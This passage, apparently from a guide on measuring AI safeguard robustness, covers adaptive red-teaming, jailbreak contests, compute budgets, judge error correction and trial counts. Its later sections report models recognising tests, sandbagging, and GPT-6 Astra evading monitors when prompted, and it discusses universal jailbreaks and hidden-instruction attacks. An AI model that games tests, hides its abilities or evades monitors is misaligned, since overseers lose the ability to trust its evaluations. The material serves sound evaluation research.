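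The search is designed to return to weak spots, so Kimi's 77% failure rate can't be taken as its failure rate in ordinary use. The figure also includes false statements and needless refusals, so it isn't a jailbreak rate. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination once and give no confidence intervals. When they broke down the results by ability, a few scores were even lower under adaptive testing, including Kimi's for following instructions. The experiment is good evidence that fixed prompts miss failures, though it doesn't estimate reliably how many.

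It also shows that the results of adaptive tests depend heavily on which model writes them. Against the same target, the average failure rate was 58% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Differences between test writers accounted for 74% of the variation in results, and differences between judges for only 6%. A company could therefore get a reassuringly low failure rate by using a weak attacker, so evaluators should name the attacker model and report its results on a target with known weaknesses.

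The skill of the attacker matters even when the building blocks of the attacks are fixed. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from its building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks met this standard, compared with 385 of the expert's 500. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's did. Both methods found the same domains weak, which suggests that a low-effort random search can show where a model is vulnerable, though it greatly underestimates the degree of vulnerability.

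Neither set produced a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5, the model whose cyber safeguards the UK institute had defeated in six hours. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because of their cost, and Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to level off against the most robust models. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI tested the model after the institute did, in the week of June 29, 2026. But a company that had only FAR.AI's result could have concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model.

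A fixed set of prompts can also make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote its fixed prompts to jailbreak past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not been used in training. It also ran adaptive attackers over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt in the budget. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. Both target the model without its production filters, so their results belong only in the refusal column of a coverage table.

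### What public contests add

Public contests bring in attackers whom the developer didn't choose. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, took 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks from its 2026 competitions and replayed them against OpenAI's models. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra did much better in OpenAI's own automated test, resisting 99.79% of hidden instructions. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). Gray Swan's result is almost three times as high. The tests used different scenarios, but the gap suggests that the contestants found attacks that worked better on Astra than OpenAI's did.

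Even 8.5% may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The contests that supplied the attacks ended in April and OpenAI released Astra in September, so the contestants could not adjust their attacks to Astra's answers. Once a contest is over, its attacks become another fixed set. Evaluators who need the adaptive result have to run a new contest against the new model.

The UK institute used data from another Gray Swan contest to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. It found only a weak relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A high score on a science benchmark therefore doesn't justify leaving a row of the coverage table empty.

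### Existing lists and the risk that they go stale

Evaluators can draw on several published lists, which classify different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and by the stage of the model's life cycle. Its taxonomy helps evaluators describe the attacker and find threats outside the eight families, such as tampering with training data. MITRE ATLAS catalogues tactics and techniques used against AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for language models lists risks in applications, including prompt injection and agents with too much power, so it is a better starting point for the online shop than for the biology chatbot.

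Benchmarks such as HarmBench, with 400 cases, and JailbreakBench, with 100, supply harmful requests for testing. A long list of requests does not ensure broad coverage, because testers may deliver all of them in the same way. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares a model's answers to hazardous requests with and without an attack, which separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks come closest to a list of families, but its tests cover only fixed attacks in direct conversation, so they leave out agents and retraining.

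Zhang and colleagues use a coverage table to look for combinations of risk and ability that nobody has tested. Its rows are 12 categories of risk, and its columns are nine abilities, such as reasoning and tool use. It has no column for account monitoring, so a company that wants to know whether its monitoring works would need a table that has one.

Evaluators can publish the families, the coverage table and the minimum efforts while keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly. If individual prompts are published, developers may train against them until their models pass without becoming safer. Publishing the families is less risky, because a patched attack can often be reworked. Timm and colleagues expected attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, since developers patch the ones that circulate widely, but they found that the underlying mechanism often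 still works in a new form.

If a developer then trains against a whole family and the model resists fresh examples, the model has become safer against that family, which is the purpose of the list. The remaining danger is a family that isn't on the list. If testers find one during the open part of the test plan, they should add it to the next version.

Publishing the families helps attackers little, since FAR.AI drew most of its building blocks from public papers, code repositories and online forums. Keeping the prompts secret does more harm, because outsiders can't check whether the tests were any good, though an independent evaluator with access to the prompts could check for them. The developer also needs to see successful attacks to repair the model, and FAR.AI shared full transcripts privately with the companies concerned. However, prompts that a developer has seen no longer count as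 held-out attacks.

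## Scoring attacks and drawing out the model's full ability

Two evaluators can run the same attacks on the same model and report different results. One may count a request as answered if any of 10 tries succeeds, while the other allows a single try. One may give the model better tools, or use a stricter judge to decide which answers are harmful. The model may also recognise one of the tests as a test and behave differently. These differences can move the model's score across a threshold even when its weights haven't changed.

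### Computing budgets

Elicitation depends on the token budget as well as on tools and prompts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. An agent can use millions of them on a long task, so evaluators usually cap the number to control costs. If the agent reaches the cap, they record a failure, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much of models' ability these caps hide. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working record grew too long, a summary replaced the older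 part.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
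| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. When their budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance improved by about 25%, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench scores, however, hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

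The institute's hacking tests showed larger effects. In one set, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed equally often at tasks that take about 14 hours.

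Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget every year to make results comparable will underestimate how fast models are improving.

Attackers can afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so $2,000 would pay for about 200 attempts.

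Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added 25 points when it learned whether each one was correct, but only 9 points when it didn't. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice trying to grow a pathogen may not know for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Evaluators should choose the scoring rule that fits their threat model, since an attacker who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains less from having both.

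### Showing that elicitation was adequate

The most useful evidence is a curve of the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

> growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 is classed as weak. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Its growth is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, so the evaluator should raise the token cap or report 43% as a minimum. For all ten models the institute tested on its set of hacking tasks, growth was still above 1 at 50 million tokens.

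A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because a time limit or a poor tool can also stop progress. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. If many failed runs ended with a crashed tool, for example, they should repair the tool and test again. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much the result would improve with more engineering work. An evaluator can estimate this by recording the score after each week of work on the tools. If the last week still brought a large gain, the work ended too early.

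In some tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 15, and fails the other 45 for lack of ability, its true success rate lies between 40% and 55%.

Automated attackers need elicitation as well. In early experiments for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, then trained an open-weight model for the job. In long conversations, this model stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. Even with shorter conversations and firmer instructions, it refused to attack three times, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting the attacker's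 refusals as successful defences would make Gemini look safer than it was.

### Choosing what to count

The attack success rate is easy to measure, but the single-try rate doesn't show what a persistent attacker can achieve. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success on each try against model A, while against model B half of the requests have a 2% chance and the rest never work. Both models have a single-try success rate of 1%, but after 400 independent tries at each of 100 requests, the attacker would have answers to about 98 requests from model A and 50 from model B.

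The effort needed for a first success, such as the hours the UK institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, is closer to what a defender wants to know. If nobody succeeds, the evaluator learns only that success takes more effort than the testers spent.

For automated attacks, Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 100 attempts cost $10 each and 5 succeed, the cost per success is $200. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra money goes to runs that have already failed. The lowest point shows what a sensible attacker would pay. The budget at that point can be too low for a capability evaluation, though, since the hardest tasks may need far more. METR (2026) notes that evaluators also need a common unit, such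 as dollars, to compare an agent's spending with a human expert's.

An attacker may succeed often and with little effort but still gain nothing because the model's answers are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used human labellers who could mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. That is a reasonable way to test refusals, but readers can learn little from it about how dangerous the answers are.

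Trials that measure how much a model helps novices indicate danger more directly than attack success rates do, but they are too slow to repeat after every repair to a filter. A company might run one trial to decide how dangerous the unprotected model is, then use attack success rates to check each new version of the safeguards.

### Comparing attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and if each test measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, but jailbreak studies often make similar comparisons.

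One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. It drew 392 answers to each request with its own method and scored the most promising one, but drew only one answer per request with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the number of tries might explain most of the gap.

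Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each harmful request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, without disguising it, at a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although the judges were not identical. A sophisticated attack should therefore be called effective only if it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

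Even when the number of tries matches, the requests may be poor examples of the harm. The same comparison used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its 10 requests about political activities.

The judge can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected result is:

> reported rate = detection rate × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

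The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose two models give harmful answers half of the time. The judge has a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first model, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. It is right 80% of the time on both models, but it flags 46% of the first model's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's.

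A company that compares a model before and after a repair should therefore keep the requests, the number of tries and the budget the same, and check the judge again on the new answers. If the repair changes the style of the model's refusals, the judge may misclassify them. Differences in style between models have already caused this kind of error. Two judges often classified Claude 2.1's safe answers as harmful because of their style.

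### How often automated judges are wrong

ADVERSA (March 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges. The judges scored each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. Four of the 15 conversations met this standard, and all three judges agreed on each.

Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was flat or soft. For example, when GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing e-mail, two judges scored the response 1 and Gemini scored it 2. This kind of disagreement doesn't affect a success rate that counts only scores of 4 or higher, but it would if evaluators counted any engagement with the topic as a success. ADVERSA was a small pilot with no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right or whether all three made the same mistakes.

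*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on average when tested on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so adding judges is no substitute for human checks.

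The test was unusually hard because the sample left out the many plain refusals that the initial judge had recognised. The models and judges are also old now. The results are better evidence that judges fail on difficult cases than that they fail half the time in ordinary use.

Judges can also understate an attacker's success. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers, most of which had been hard for automated judges to score. The person found 494 breaches, while the judges found 402 and missed 31% of those the person had found.

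False alarms distort results most when evaluators try an attack many times and count one flagged answer as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent. An attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 64% of requests after 50 tries each (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 variants of a request. Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but became the weakest when the researchers accounted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

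### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation above for the true rate:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978) to correct for a judge's errors. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and flags 3% of all answers. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 114 are harmful, and the judge catches 102 of them. It also flags 198 harmless answers, so about two thirds of its 300 flags are wrong.

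When harm is rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate were 3.5%, the formula would give a negative number. An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the judge caught only 70% of harmful answers, the corrected rate would rise from 1.1% to 1.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise found that false alarms cause most of the error when the content is rare.

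Evaluators have to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, θ:

> variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

Here p is the reported rate among n test answers, f is the false-alarm rate, d is the detection rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that people have labelled harmless and harmful. With 10,000 test answers, 200 labelled harmless ones and 50 labelled harmful ones, the 95% interval is roughly 1.1% plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. This is consistent with a model that never gives a harmful answer and with one that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time. With 2,000 labelled harmless answers, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points. Adding more test answers would barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number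 of harmless labels.

The correction also fails if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, the denominator is close to zero, which magnifies small errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in the work of customer-facing agents. In one test it reported none, and no formula can recover the true number from that result.

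Evaluators also cannot safely borrow a judge's error rates from another test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the target model. Evaluators should therefore label a sample of answers for each attack family, and a new sample after any repair that changes how the model answers.

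When harm is rare, having people read every flagged answer may be easier. In the example, they would read 300 answers and confirm 102. Dividing 102 by the detection rate of 90% gives about 113 harmful answers, or 1.1%. With this method, the evaluators don't need to know the false-alarm rate.

### Models that recognise the test

Even a perfect judge can score only what the model does during the test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three groups of extreme scenarios that tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often said it suspected a test, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in the scenarios to match its behaviour in reality (quoted in Willison, 2025).

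Later models voice such suspicions more often. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did so significantly more than its predecessors, although the effect on its behaviour was modest. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which model is more suspicious.

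A model that recognises a capability test might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being caught, though this does not show that it sandbags unprompted. The result weakens the case for trusting a flat curve of score against budget, because a model that holds back would also produce one.

Evaluators often search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion or sandbagging. OpenAI reports that this is harder with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to Forkast, monitoring only actions works better on Astra than on Sol.

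Evaluators can also make scenarios more realistic, or separately report the runs in which the model says it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 runs, but in none of the 400 where it voices this suspicion. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate in the other 600 runs is 1%, which is probably a better guide to real use. Even that rate may be too low if the model suspected a test in some of those runs without saying so. For capability tests, evaluators can train the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to underperform on purpose.

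A clean result proves more when a safe and an unsafe system would have performed more differently on the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for attacks. If an attack beats weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failed attack cuts the odds that the safeguards are weak by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). If it beats strong safeguards 85% of the time instead, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). The attack's success rate against weak safeguards is 90% in both cases, so an evaluator can't judge from that rate alone how much a failed attack proves.

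Evaluation awareness limits how much evaluators can learn by running more tests. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use and, if it would, a 40% chance that it would recognise the whole set of tests and behave well throughout. A clean result can then lower their estimate of misbehaviour from 10% to about 4% at best (0.04 / 0.94), even after a million prompts. To lower it further, they need tests that the model is less likely to recognise, or a different kind of evidence.

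The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises this objection to a honeypot in which OpenAI hid a second "flag" (the token that proves a hacking task is solved) in the software running the test. The post argues that a model faking good values could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain.

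Monitoring real use is another source of evidence, because it doesn't require evaluators to build a convincing imitation. OpenAI now checks for misalignment whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to.

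## Deciding how many trials are enough

Testers learn very little if they send a chatbot ten harmful requests and get no harmful answer, because a chatbot that answers one such request in ten would pass that test 35% of the time. The invented biology claim allows a usable answer to at most 1 request in 100, so evaluators need enough trials that a worse chatbot would probably fail at least one.

### What a clean result supports

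Let p be the chance that a single trial produces a harmful answer. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chances multiply:

> chance of a clean result in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each trial, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will produce no harmful answers. With 299 trials, that chance drops just below 5%. Evaluators who run 299 trials without a harmful answer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

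To find the number of trials for another rate, they solve the equation for n:

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

The online shop's limit of 1 hostile e-mail in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. The rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After n clean trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3.

The 95% describes the method. If evaluators used it on many models with rates of 1% or more, they would wrongly pass at most 5% of them. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular model is safe, because that probability also depends on what the evaluators knew before the test.

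A plan that allows no failures often rejects models that are within the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has a 78% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 299 trials. Evaluators can instead plan 473 trials and allow one failure, or 628 and allow two, with the same 95% confidence. They have to choose the plan before they see any results.

Even a very low failure rate can mean many harmful answers once the public uses the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate, so 10 million requests at a rate of 0.01% would produce about 1,000 failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a billion people running agents continuously, in which case a one-in-a-billion failure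 would happen regularly. Ruling out that rate by direct testing would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: its harm rate is either an unacceptable p₁ or an acceptable p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the unacceptable rate divided by the chance at the acceptable one:

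> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Evaluators multiply their earlier odds of the unacceptable rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the unacceptable rate.

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model answers either 0.1% or 0.05% of such requests harmfully. The chance of no harmful answers on all 520 is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. If the evaluators had thought the two rates equally likely, a result with no harmful answers would reduce the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, so it is almost no evidence against it. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07, and the same result would reduce the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

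At those higher rates, even one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the safer hypothesis, since a model with a 1% rate would average about five. However, a single reproduced failure is enough to show that the model can produce the answer at all, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

How much evidence is needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds. Kaur's rule then requires a ratio of 1/100 or less before release. The table gives the number of independent clean trials needed for several standards. In each, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

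| Unacceptable rate | To show a lower rate at 95% confidence | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Comparing two models takes more trials than setting a limit for one. Evaluators need about 3,679 trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%.

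### The rate below which testing cannot certify safety

The number of trials grows as the rate falls, so at some point nobody can afford the test. If N is the largest affordable number of independent trials, r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and τ is the required likelihood ratio, the lowest rate that a clean result can address is:

> lowest rate ≈ −ln(τ) / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and r at one half, and requires only that a clean result halve the odds (τ = 0.5). The lowest rate is then about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

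The limit of 100,000 attempts is an assumption about cost, and it doesn't fit every test. A developer might send a chatbot 10 million short requests, which would lower the limit to a rate of about 1 in 7 million. But attempts in the hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular cost $10 on average, so 100,000 of them would cost $1 million. In a trial where each novice works for a month, even 299 participants would be a lot.

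Evaluators can often learn more by improving the attacks than by adding trials. One of Kaur's attacks beats weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. A single failed attempt with it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials on a benchmark that has to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. Five failed attempts with the attack that beats strong safeguards 85% of the time provide less evidence than that single failure.

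For adaptive attacks like these, one trial is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each after reading the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. Evaluators also have to measure the two success rates on reference models, one with safeguards known to be weak and the other with safeguards known to be strong. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and few developers publish the measurements that would replace them.

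Importance sampling, a rare-event method, can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies it by sampling from a second model that fails more often than the original. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries and the second model gives it once in a hundred. Researchers can count each such answer from the second model as one ten-thousandth of a failure, which corrects for its higher rate. The estimate becomes unreliable if the second model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, because the few examples that appear get very large weights.

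Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second model by sampling from the original and periodically shifting samples towards partly written answers whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule for scoring such estimates. The rule can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

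These methods could let evaluators go below Kaur's limit, which assumes direct sampling. But importance sampling of this kind estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, so it can't find prompts that evaluators haven't thought to try.

### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that testers draw each trial at random from the situations the claim covers. Requests may differ in how likely they are to succeed, as long as testers don't favour the easy or the hard ones. If testers use a ready-made benchmark, the limit they calculate applies to requests like those in the benchmark.

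Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most users aren't attackers, so this difference alone doesn't make the benchmarks a poor test of misuse. Comparing them with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

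Attackers don't draw requests at random either. Someone who finds one wording that works will use it again, and their success rate may then be close to 100%. A 1% limit on the success rate of random requests doesn't protect against that person, so the biology evaluation also needs a separate search for universal jailbreaks.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and that the judge catches every harmful answer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops tests of a safety threshold that allow for an imperfect judge.

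### Why trials are rarely independent

Evaluators who run 5,000 trials usually write 500 requests and try each ten times, or write ten variations on each of 500 templates. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse again, so the tenth try adds less information than the first.

Statisticians describe the similarity within a group by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For n trials in groups of m:

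> effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 5,000 trials are run in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the divisor is 5.5 and the trials count as about 909 independent ones. If no failures occur, the result supports an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.06% that 5,000 independent trials would support.

Suppose a model answers some harmful requests half of the time and refuses the others every time, which produces a correlation of about 0.5 between repeated tries of the same request. Ten tries will almost certainly reveal a vulnerable request, but five would reveal it 97% of the time. If the model refuses all 500 requests on every try, the evaluators can conclude that fewer than about 0.6% of such requests are vulnerable (3/500), and that the average rate of harmful answers is therefore below about 0.3%. Repeating the same requests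 more times would hardly lower these limits, so the evaluators need new requests to learn more.

Correlations this high have been observed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models were judging answers, and attacks may behave differently. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones.

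The formula is only an approximation. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) applies it to a dataset of 25,028 rows from 500 questions and gets an effective size of 812. Resampling whole questions and measuring how much an estimated cutoff varied gave an effective size of about 1,300. For clean results, Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model, which represents the groups directly, rather than putting the effective size into the original formula.

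If a round finds no failures, evaluators also can't use its results to estimate the correlation. They have to use an estimate from an earlier round or a similar model, or assume a high value to be safe. Repeats are more useful when evaluators expect each request to work only rarely, say 2% of the time, because a few tries would usually miss the weakness.

Reports should state what they count as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can work out that the share of vulnerable prompts was probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but they can't work out the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

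### Stopping when the numbers look good

Suppose the evaluators plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, and one trial produces a harmful answer. They remember that 473 trials with one failure would also support the claim, so they run 174 more, get no more harmful answers and pass the model.

Extending the test after a failure breaks the 95% guarantee. If the true failure rate is 1%, the first 299 trials produce no failures 5.0% of the time. The extension adds another 2.6 percentage points, for a false-pass rate of 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 trials with two failures allowed, raises the rate to 9.3%. Each plan would have been valid if the evaluators had chosen it at the start, but here they stop at whichever point lets the model pass.

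Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps adding trials and rechecking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result even when there is nothing to find. To measure the effect on leaderboards, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times as results arrived. The methods they tested should have produced a false statement in at most 5% of runs, but did so in 30% to 51%.

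The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials and look at the results once. Evaluators who want to look a few times can schedule the looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With three looks at 1.67% each, for example, they would need 408 clean trials to pass the model at the first look, instead of the 299 needed with a single look.

### Tests that allow a look after every trial

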